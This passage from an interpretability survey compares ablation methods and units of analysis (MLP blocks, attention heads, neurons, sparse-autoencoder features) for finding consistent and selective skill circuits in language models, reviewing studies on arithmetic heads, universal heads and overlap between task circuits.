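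*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison. It reports gains from averaging several methods and from discarding connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. The team that discarded these connections also changed the selection in other ways. Its method matched or beat EAP-IG on several tasks but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14 (lower is better).

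The benchmark standardizes the choice of ablation but does not show that the choice is right. It tests circuits by patching and, as Mueller and colleagues expected, circuits found by patching did better than those found by ablating with means or optimal constants. The benchmark also does not test selectivity.

### When zero is the right value

Zero ablation removes the constant part of a component's output, which may be what a researcher wants to study. Suppose a head adds the same "answer in German" signal on every German prompt. Its mean output over those prompts includes the signal, so mean ablation preserves it, as does patching from another German prompt, but zero ablation removes it. Similarly, Miller and colleagues argue that in indirect object identification, zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while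 mean ablation suits those who take that behavior as given.

Zeroing also needs no reference texts, so a researcher can apply the same intervention to arithmetic, German and coding. And it matches permanent deletion, which leaves a component's output at zero unless someone adds a constant to compensate.

Li and Subramani provide the best evidence that conclusions from zeroing can hold under another method. They repeated their main experiments on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters using mean ablation, with averages taken from corrupted texts. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of components and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. The gap between the damage from removing a task's own circuit and from removing other tasks' circuits stayed small for EAP-IG's components, at 0.7 points with zeroing and 1.6 with mean ablation.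 For its neurons, the gap grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points, so zeroing had, if anything, understated how selective they were.

Two differences from the experiment on Gemma's head 3 make this agreement less surprising. Li and Subramani chose their circuits with EAP-IG and RelP and varied only the method of removing them, whereas the Gemma experimenter used zeroing to search for a single head. They also removed dozens of components or many neurons together, which can ruin performance under either method, while one misleading constant can decide the result for a single head. Zero ablation therefore seems safer for testing units already found by other means than for finding them.

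## Blocks, heads, neurons and features as units

Even when researchers use the same removal method, a model can look localized or distributed depending on the size of the parts they remove. The whole model matters for every example of every skill, so as a unit it is perfectly consistent but not at all selective. A single weight might matter for a few additions and nothing else. It would be very selective but inconsistent, because most additions would not depend on it.

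The same thing happens at intermediate sizes. Suppose an MLP block has only four neurons. One matters for 12 + 35, another for 47 + 63, a third for 80 + 11, and the last for completing a sentence with a name. No neuron matters for more than one sum, but the block matters for all three, so it looks like a part used consistently for addition. It also matters for the name, so it isn't selective. Larger units increase the overlap both between examples of one skill and between different skills, so the choice of unit alone creates some trade-off between consistency and selectivity.

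### Components and neurons in the same models

Li and Subramani measured this trade-off in two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the units in the top 10% for at least half of that task's examples.

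Reuse, their measure of consistency, is the average share of an example's top units that belong to this circuit. To measure selectivity, Li and Subramani removed the circuit S_T of each task T and computed

gap(T) = drop(T, S_T) − the average drop(T, S_U) over the other five tasks U

The table gives the median reuse across models and tasks, and the mean gap and necessity.

| Units and scoring method | Reuse | Selectivity gap | Necessity |
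|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

Components recur across examples but are barely selective. Neurons are selective, and their reuse is low but still well above chance. If each example's top 10% of neurons were random, a typical neuron would appear in about a tenth of the examples, so none would appear in half of them and reuse would be zero.

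Component circuits and neuron circuits differ in selectivity partly because removing them deletes different amounts of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24 of 234 components, and EAP-IG fills nearly all of these places with MLP blocks, as expected given that each block combines the effects of 9,216 neurons. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so removing such a circuit deletes most of its neurons, and any skill is unlikely to survive. The average neuron circuit in the same model has 2,242 neurons, or about 1% of the total. Neuron circuits also become less selective as they grow. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons rather than 10%, the gaps fell to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP. A fairer comparison would remove components and neurons in amounts that harm general text prediction equally.

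High reuse does not show that a circuit performs the skill, either. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest early in training, at 44–67% across tasks, when the model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was still near chance.

The scoring method also changes the circuit considerably. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units in both circuits by the number in either. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. But the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, or about 37% of their components if equal in size. Switching the method therefore changed the components more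 than switching the task did. For neurons, the overlap was 0.16 between methods and near zero between tasks, except for the two ARC sets.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads. At the last position of the prompt, one head directs 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another directs 74% to the body of the prompt, and attends especially to the digits in additions and the names in indirect object identification. The third attends especially to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These patterns suggest that the heads have general-purpose roles, but they show only where the heads take information from, not what they do with it.

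Li and Subramani also removed the components that one task's circuit contains and another's lacks, this time counting only components that appeared in every example. For most tasks, removing these exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, these components almost certainly include several whole MLP blocks, because the top 10% for addition contains all 28 blocks, while the top 10% for other tasks contains only 17 to 22 on average. Addition therefore seems to need some blocks that the other tasks can partly do without. The difference may also reflect how the tasks are scored, since a damaged model can still guess many multiple-choice answers but almost no sums.

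### Sparse-autoencoder features

If superposition makes each neuron represent several features, the features themselves might be better units. They could be selective and still recur whenever the model uses the same concept. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B using 425,984 features from 26 published sparse autoencoders, one for the residual stream after each layer.

Feature circuits were about as selective as neuron circuits. The mean gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, although the average feature circuit had only 226 units, about a tenth as many as the average neuron circuit. Features recurred only a little more often than neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of this difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Component circuits in the same model had at least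 91% reuse on every task.

Li and Subramani removed the 256 features in the circuit for indirect object identification, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each example's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the features common to many examples represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

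Better autoencoders would probably not solve this problem. Even if every feature represented exactly one concept, a feature for "Mary" would matter only in sentences about Mary. Larger autoencoders tend to split features into narrower ones, so Li and Subramani also tried autoencoders with four times as many features on three tasks. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. The autoencoders also left between 6% and 53% of the variance in the residual stream unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani left this unexplained part in place, so a feature circuit cannot include whatever the model computes with it.

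### Small circuits of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have underrated neurons as units. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. They replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons with their means and left the attention heads intact.

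Replacing all but about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons almost fully preserved its preference for the right verb form. Replacing only those 200 almost eliminated it. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits of neurons that performed equally well.

Earlier studies found neurons to be poor units partly because they examined the entries of an MLP block's output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits of these entries needed about 100 times as many units as circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align features with neurons, while nothing encourages it to align them with individual output entries. They also found smaller circuits when they scored neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients.

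These results are compatible with Li and Subramani's, because a small circuit doesn't have to be consistent or selective. Each sentence type follows one template, so the experiment doesn't show that the same neurons matter for agreement in ordinary text. It also doesn't show whether removing them would harm other skills.

Measured reuse also depends on the size of the circuits. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of neurons for each example, or between about 23,000 and 35,000, which is more than 100 times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement. If a few hundred neurons have most of the effect on the output, the rest of the top 10% may change almost at random from one example to the next. Measured reuse would then be low even if the important neurons always recurred. Reuse was also low when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons per example.

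Reuse can also be low because neurons have clear, separate functions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons behind the answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They hand-picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. By scaling a single "say a capital" neuron, they could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. That neuron matters across the task, but a Texas neuron should matter mainly for questions about Texas. The reuse score would therefore be low even if the model solved every question by the same steps.

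A group of neurons may be a better unit than a single neuron or a whole block. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing tasks in advance. They found the five most influential neurons in each layer for each of 10 million prompts, grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often, and tested the groups on another 10 million prompts. A group passed the test on a prompt if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, while keeping it and removing nearly all other neurons in some of its layers preserved the prediction.

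One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the group shifted the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (identical predictions score 0), while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues then kept only the six neurons, along with four that matter on many kinds of prompts, and removed the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, which produced a median shift of only 0.053. The group is also highly selective, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed ended in "an".

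However, choosing a word after "an" is much narrower than a skill. When Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the groups, it labelled 42.3% as completing common phrases and only 3.7% as retrieval or computation. At least one group passed on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. Even on those prompts, a group may account for the contribution of only one layer. So the trade-off between consistency and selectivity is not inevitable, but nobody has shown that small groups can avoid it for a whole skill.

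### Mixed mechanisms or shared machinery

When two tasks depend on the same block, they may share a mechanism, or the block may contain a separate one for each. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that an ordinary circuit search can mix mechanisms without any sign that it has done so. They ran a search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of two tasks: addition, and naming the object in a particular box after reading what each box contains. The search produced a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, on a scale where the full model scores 1.

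Circuits found on either task alone did poorly on the other. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits and 70% in only one. The units were connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, so two tasks could use the same components but connect them differently.

Mixing can also happen within a task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that models use different circuits for different templates of one task. Such differences may partly explain why neurons are reused so little, but probably not for addition, because Li and Subramani posed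 all the sums in the same format.

Some tasks share individual neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that help compute both plain sums and answers about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. The neurons form clusters that track different repeating patterns in the sum, such as whether it is odd or even and what its last digit is.

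To confirm that the tasks share a computation, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the residual stream from one task to another. For example, they expected that copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months would make the model answer "February". Across the months, weekdays and hours tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. When they copied from a months question into an addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Finding the same neurons in both circuits would not have shown that the circuits' results were interchangeable.

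A similar swap could test other pairs of tasks, but the researcher first needs a specific idea of what the tasks have in common. It is easy to predict how a sum should affect the answer to a question about months, but much harder to predict its effect on a science question. For such pairs, the researcher could instead divide a shared block into the neurons that matter most for each task and remove equal numbers of each. If the mechanisms are separate, this should produce a double dissociation, in which removing each group mainly impairs its own task. If the tasks share machinery, no division should produce this result on new examples.

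Li and Subramani's experiments on neuron circuits come close to this test, although they removed neurons throughout the model rather than within one shared block. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks by 55–72%. Removing another task's neurons reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%. This suggests that the blocks contain largely separate mechanisms for unrelated tasks. The remaining damage could come from losing mechanisms that the tasks share, such as the general processing that Li and Subramani suspect MLP blocks perform for every task, or from losing so many neurons at once.

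## Attention heads that one skill depends on

Attention heads are much smaller than MLP blocks, so a head is more likely to serve only one skill. Bair and colleagues searched six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models for heads that maths, coding, swearing or rhyming depends on. They left every MLP block intact.

### Removing heads in random groups

Bair and colleagues remove many heads at once and then work out which ones were responsible for the damage. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, they proceed as follows:

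1. Draw 100 random groups of about 20 heads (2% of the model's 1,024), balanced so that every head belongs to about two groups.
2. Zero the outputs of each group in turn, and record the model's accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions.
3. Estimate each head's effect from the 100 accuracies.
4. Remove the five heads whose removal seems to do the most harm, and test the model on the full datasets.

In the third step there are 1,024 unknown effects but only 100 measurements, so infinitely many sets of effects fit the data. Lasso regression chooses among them by minimizing

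(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here M is the number of groups, yᵢ is the accuracy without group i, and b is an estimate of the intact model's accuracy. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if group i contains head j and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the change in accuracy from removing head j. The first term penalizes a poor fit. The second penalizes nonzero effects, so the solution attributes the lost accuracy to a few heads.

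This works only under two assumptions, sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the skill. Additivity means that removing several heads together does about as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If both hold, the number of groups needed grows roughly as k log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total number of heads. For 5 important heads among 1,024, this is about 27, times a constant that the theory does not specify.

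Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has six attention heads and answers 80% of questions correctly when intact. A researcher tests it four times, each time removing a different group of three heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 1, 4, 5 | 30% |
| 2, 4, 6 | 50% |
| 3, 5, 6 | 80% |

One explanation is that removing head 1 lowers the score by 20 points, removing head 4 lowers it by 30, and removing any other head has no effect. Another, which fits equally well, is that removing heads 1, 2 and 5 lowers the score by 20, 30 and 30 points, while removing head 3 raises it by 30. The absolute effects add up to 50 points in the first explanation and 110 in the second, so Lasso selects the first over the second.

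Suppose instead that heads 1 and 4 can each perform the other's function. Accuracy then falls only in the second row, where both are missing. Nothing in the data distinguishes them from head 5, so the method can miss redundant heads.

On GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, a fast search with 100 evaluations found five heads whose removal lowered the score by 48.4 points. Removing each head individually, which takes 1,024 evaluations, identified five that together lowered it by 47.9. A slow search that repeats this process after choosing each head found five that lowered it by 55.4. For rhyming, the fast search did much worse than the slow one, with a drop of 34.5 points against 59.3.

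The method also saves fewer evaluations than these counts suggest. Bair and colleagues try several group sizes and numbers of groups, then keep the combination whose heads do the most damage when removed. Running all nine recommended combinations would take 1,800 evaluations, more than removing each of the 1,024 heads once.

### What five heads cost

The table gives the drop in points after removing five heads, with the standard deviation over repeated searches. MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems.

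| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
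| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |

Removing the maths heads reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.6% to 22.1%, but lowered its average on four general tests by only 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy fell by 40.6 points and the general average also fell by 1.0. Removing five random heads from Llama lowered its GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points, which gives the maths heads a necessity score of about 0.44. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their means, instead of zeroing them, still lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, so the result does not depend on zeroing.

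Removing the coding heads had less effect on the Llama models, which kept most of their coding ability. The Qwen models lost nearly all of theirs, and Qwen-2.5-14B solved no MBPP problems. But the damage was less selective in the Qwen models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the general average fell by 3.7 points, which includes a drop of 9.1 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

The large spreads for swearing and rhyming mean that different searches found heads of very different importance. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, and the search used six of them. Most of the prompts ask for lists of swear words to avoid or filter out, and the score is the number of profanities in the answers. The swearing heads might therefore affect the model's tendency to print such words rather than its knowledge of them.

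The strongest evidence that the heads serve maths is that they transfer between tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads found with GSM8K reduced accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations, by 60.2 points. Disabling those found with Arithmetic reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points. The drop on Arithmetic can't be explained by heads that keep long answers coherent, because Arithmetic is scored by comparing possible answers. Such heads could otherwise look specific to maths or coding, since GSM8K and MBPP need longer answers while all four general tests are multiple choice.

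In Llama-3.2-1B, the alternative explanation is harder to dismiss. Removing the GSM8K heads reduced the GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% but the Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so the model hardly needs these heads for calculation. The largest drop on GSM8K was in a Qwen model, but Bair and colleagues report no Arithmetic results for the Qwen models, so it is unknown whether removing the heads also impaired calculation there. Four of the five maths heads they list for Qwen-2.5-7B are in its first two layers, and one of these four is also on the list for rhyming.

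### Universal heads and multiple-choice heads

The search also found heads that matter for many skills. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the results above. Removing head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B (L1H29, counting both from 0) lowered the model's accuracy on the two maths tests by 81.3 points, nearly all of it. Scores also fell by 63.4 points on coding and 37.9 on the general tests. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K and answered every MBPP problem with a function that checks for prime numbers.

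Calling L1H29 "universal" is a slight exaggeration, since the model's swearing and rhyming scores barely changed without it. But excluding such heads matters for the argument about modularity, because maths in Llama-3.1-8B depends on L1H29 at least as much as on the five maths heads. Those five are selective partly because Bair and colleagues excluded heads that were not selective.

Another kind of head seems to process a test's format. Bair and colleagues applied their method to WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing L0H14 alone reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell just as far on MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, but by only 1.3 points on the GSM8K math problems. Accuracy on the ARC science questions, which are also multiple-choice,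 was unaffected. The head therefore seems to process something WMDP and MMLU share, perhaps the way they present the options.

Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head, but the search found none in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing five heads lowered the score on each part of WMDP by at most about 3 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that localization depends on scale. Someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a smaller model, such as Llama-3.2-3B, might test it only on WMDP biology and GSM8K and conclude that one head stores the biology. The model may have lost only the ability to answer questions in WMDP's format.

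### Heads that fetch the numbers

In a lay summary, Bair and colleagues say that five heads can be "responsible for a model's ability to do math". Most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B comes from two of them, L16H21 and L15H13. Removing these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Both also appear in the lists found with Arithmetic and with the slower searches, but the other three heads vary. With 100 evaluations, the search found on average only a third of the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage.

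In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already identified both heads in Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model. They gave the model prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a different calculation. At the final position, where the model produces the answer, L16H21 attends to the first number and L15H13 to the second. A third head, L2H2, attends to the operator.

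These heads copy the numbers but do not calculate with them. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked attention from bringing other information to the positions the heads read from, performance did not change, so each head passes on information only about the token it attends to. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's activity at each layer. The classifiers succeeded only at the final position from layer 16 onwards, where MLP neurons combine the copied numbers.

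About 200 neurons per layer are enough for this. Many implement a rough rule, such as raising the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when a subtraction has a result in that range, and the correct answer gets the highest score because many rules raise its score. The important neurons differ considerably between operations, with an average Jaccard index of 0.54 between the sets for two operations, but the three copying heads matter for all four operations.

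The attention heads that Bair and colleagues located in Llama-3.1-8B seem to handle one step of arithmetic, moving the numbers to where the model calculates. Removing these heads leaves the later neurons intact but without their inputs. This would also explain the transfer from GSM8K to Arithmetic, since a model that writes out its reasoning on a word problem must complete calculations like "12 + 35 =".

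If this is right, the two heads should also matter for questions that involve two numbers but no calculation, such as which of two years came first. The general tests contain few such questions. A direct test would be to remove L16H21 and ask the model to repeat the first number in a calculation. If the model fails, the head is selective for fetching numbers rather than for arithmetic.

This also helps explain why the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept only the skill's heads and zeroed most others. In a gentler test, Nikankin and colleagues kept six heads and all MLP blocks, and replaced the other heads' outputs with their means over arithmetic prompts. This preserved 97% of the model's performance on addition, measured by comparing the score of the right answer with the highest score. For multiplication, they had to keep 20 heads to reach 90%. The means still contain whatever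 all arithmetic prompts have in common, so the six heads and the MLP blocks supply the part that depends on the particular numbers.

### Five heads or a tenth of the components

Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks were barely selective, although both they and Bair and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B. The two studies removed very different parts of that model. Bair and colleagues removed 5 of its 672 heads, while Li and Subramani drew their circuits from the top tenth of all components, and under EAP-IG every circuit included at least half of the MLP blocks.

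They also kept components that matter for every task, while Bair and colleagues filtered out universal heads. A task might depend on a hundred shared components and two of its own. Removing all of them would then harm other tasks too, while removing only the two would harm just that task, so both results would be correct.

The studies agree most on arithmetic, since addition was the only task whose exclusive components Li and Subramani found to be selective. Arithmetic may be unusual in requiring two exact values to be brought to one position, which a few heads can do. If so, the case for modular skills in general is weaker than the arithmetic results suggest.

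### Heads whose removal helps

Bair and colleagues looked for the heads whose removal lowered accuracy the most, but removing a head can also raise accuracy. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for heads of this second kind in three models of about 3 billion parameters each. They removed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing all 175 combinations of up to three of these. They then tested the best combination on new questions.

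Accuracy rose in all 12 pairs of model and task. SmolLM3 had the largest gain, from 70.4% to 83.5% on Arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on Arithmetic and 5.2 on MBPP. The other gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points, and some could be due to chance. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP, for example, amounts to 8 of 500 problems.

A head that harms arithmetic may be useful for something else. Nguyen and colleagues show how this could arise in a toy model with three heads and two tasks. The tasks share an input that the model should ignore in the first task and multiply by a in the second. The model can't distinguish the tasks, so it learns to multiply the input by a/2 in both, which gives them the same error. They prove that training from small random weights concentrates each input in a single head. With probability 4/9, the shared input's head handles no other input. Removing that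 head eliminates the error on the first task and quadruples it on the second.

They do not claim that this explains the gains in real models, and they report accuracy only on the task they were trying to improve. Performance on other tasks may have dropped, as in the toy model, or the heads may have been of little use for any task. Removing a head might also make the model more likely to answer in the expected form. The damage from removing a head is a net effect, so a head that both helps and hinders arithmetic could have an effect near zero and look irrelevant to it.

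### Choosing heads for selectivity

Bair and colleagues ranked heads by their importance for one skill, and most of the heads they found were selective when checked against the general tests. Li and Li compared more closely related skills: counting, judging position, and comparing sizes and distances. They used three models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. To score a head, they patched in its output from an edited image with a different correct answer and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards that answer.

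In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, interfering with the 20 highest-scoring heads for each skill gave an average selectivity of −4.7 points, so it typically damaged some other skill more than the intended one. Discarding heads that appeared on more than one skill's list raised the average to 8.4 points.

Li and Li's own method, separable head selection, selects a head only if its score for the intended skill is at least λ times its highest score for any other skill. They choose λ separately for each skill to maximize selectivity on one set of questions, then test the heads on another set. This raised average selectivity in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 28.4 points, and the other two models reached 32.6 and 20.0. These averages combine two kinds of intervention. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching gave 39.5 points, while zeroing or reversing the heads' outputs gave 17.3. Position heads in the other two models had negative selectivity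 under zeroing and reversal.

The answer format mattered here too. When Li and Li searched for heads using questions answered in words, the heads they found had a selectivity of 40.1 points on such questions but only 6.7 on questions answered with an option's label. Heads found using both formats had selectivities of 32.5 and 14.9 points, respectively.

On questions that need two skills, interfering with both skills' heads did more damage than interfering with the same total number of heads made up of either skill's heads and random ones. The difference averaged 6.3 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8.1 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.3 in Gemma-4-E4B, though it was slightly negative for one pair of skills in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a different pair in Gemma-4-E4B.

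These experiments show that related skills can each have some selective heads even when their most important heads are shared. But the selection method excludes shared heads by design, so its selectivity scores do not measure how much each skill depends on them. Measuring that would also require removing the excluded heads and comparing the damage.

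## Overlap between the circuits of different tasks

Even if a skill depends on a few heads of its own, it may share most of its circuit with other skills. Researchers can check this by finding the circuit for each task and comparing the circuits. If circuits match the way people classify skills, two grammar tasks should have similar circuits that differ from the circuit for a reasoning task.

### Grammar, reasoning and facts

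Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested this in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, using a distinction from neuroscience. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings. Functional competence means using language to achieve something, which may also require reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation. Some neuroscientists believe that a single network of brain regions handles all of formal competence and little else, though others dispute this.

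The five formal tasks were:

- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun
- using "ever" only where a word like "no" permits it
- naming a category ("Roses are a type of")
- forming the singular or plural of an invented word

The five functional tasks were:

- indirect object identification
- naming the object in a particular box
- naming the color of an object in a list
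- completing a year so that a war ends after it begins
- matching countries with their capitals, in both directions

Hanna and colleagues used five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task, they ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG and kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The average circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections, and the one for object colors contained 3.00%.

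They compared circuits by overlap, measured with the Jaccard index, and by cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another. They calculated faithfulness with the formula from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which 1 means the circuit does as well on the other task as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every connection patched. The table gives the medians, averaged over the models.

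| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.11 share about 20% of their connections. This is well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2% of the connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. But formal tasks overlapped with each other hardly more than with functional ones. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between the two directions of the capitals task. The tasks about names, boxes and colors, which all require tracking a described situation, had an average overlap of 0.27. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, the clusters did not match the division between formal and functional tasks. For example, the task about years was in a cluster with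 formal tasks.

Clustering by cross-task faithfulness put all the formal tasks in one group, separate from the functional ones. In the journal version, published in June 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task needs all of them. The median faithfulness of 0.11 supports only a modest version of this claim, since it means that the typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task.

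The result also holds for units other than connections. Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison with whole components and with the individual entries of each component's output vector. They call these entries neurons, although Arora and colleagues found them to be much poorer units than the neurons inside an MLP block. In both cases, overlap again did not group the formal tasks together, but cross-task faithfulness separated them from the functional tasks more clearly than it had with connections.

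### How the two measures can disagree

Overlap counts every connection equally, but faithfulness depends on how much each connection contributes and on whether the circuit contains an unbroken path from the input to the answer.

The proportion of connections two circuits share can be a poor guide to how well one performs the other's task. In a hypothetical example, circuits A, B and C have 100 connections each. A and B share only 20, so their overlap is 20/180 = 0.11. But if those 20 account for most of B's performance on its task, A might reach 70% of the model's performance on it. A and C share 60 connections, for an overlap of 60/140 = 0.43, but A will score 0 on C's task if it lacks the one connection that carries C's answer to the output.

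Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the most important connections. They note as a weakness that a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out connections that work against that task. Circuit size also matters, since some of the circuits that did best on other tasks were large, such as those for categories and colors.

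Two tasks can also get a low score even if they share their main step, because they may need different connections to supply its input. Each circuit would then fail on the other's task.

### Evidence for reuse

An older study of a smaller model found much more overlap. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared indirect object identification with a color task in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. The study used path patching, which changes what one head passes to another while holding most other routes fixed.

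In the sentence where John gives Mary an apple, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then make the mover heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary". In the color task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the color of the pencil. Heads again detect the repeated word, "pencil", but another group, the content gatherers, then directs the mover heads towards the right color. The two circuits share 25 heads. Four more are used only in the names task and three only in the color task, so the overlap is 25/32, or 78%.

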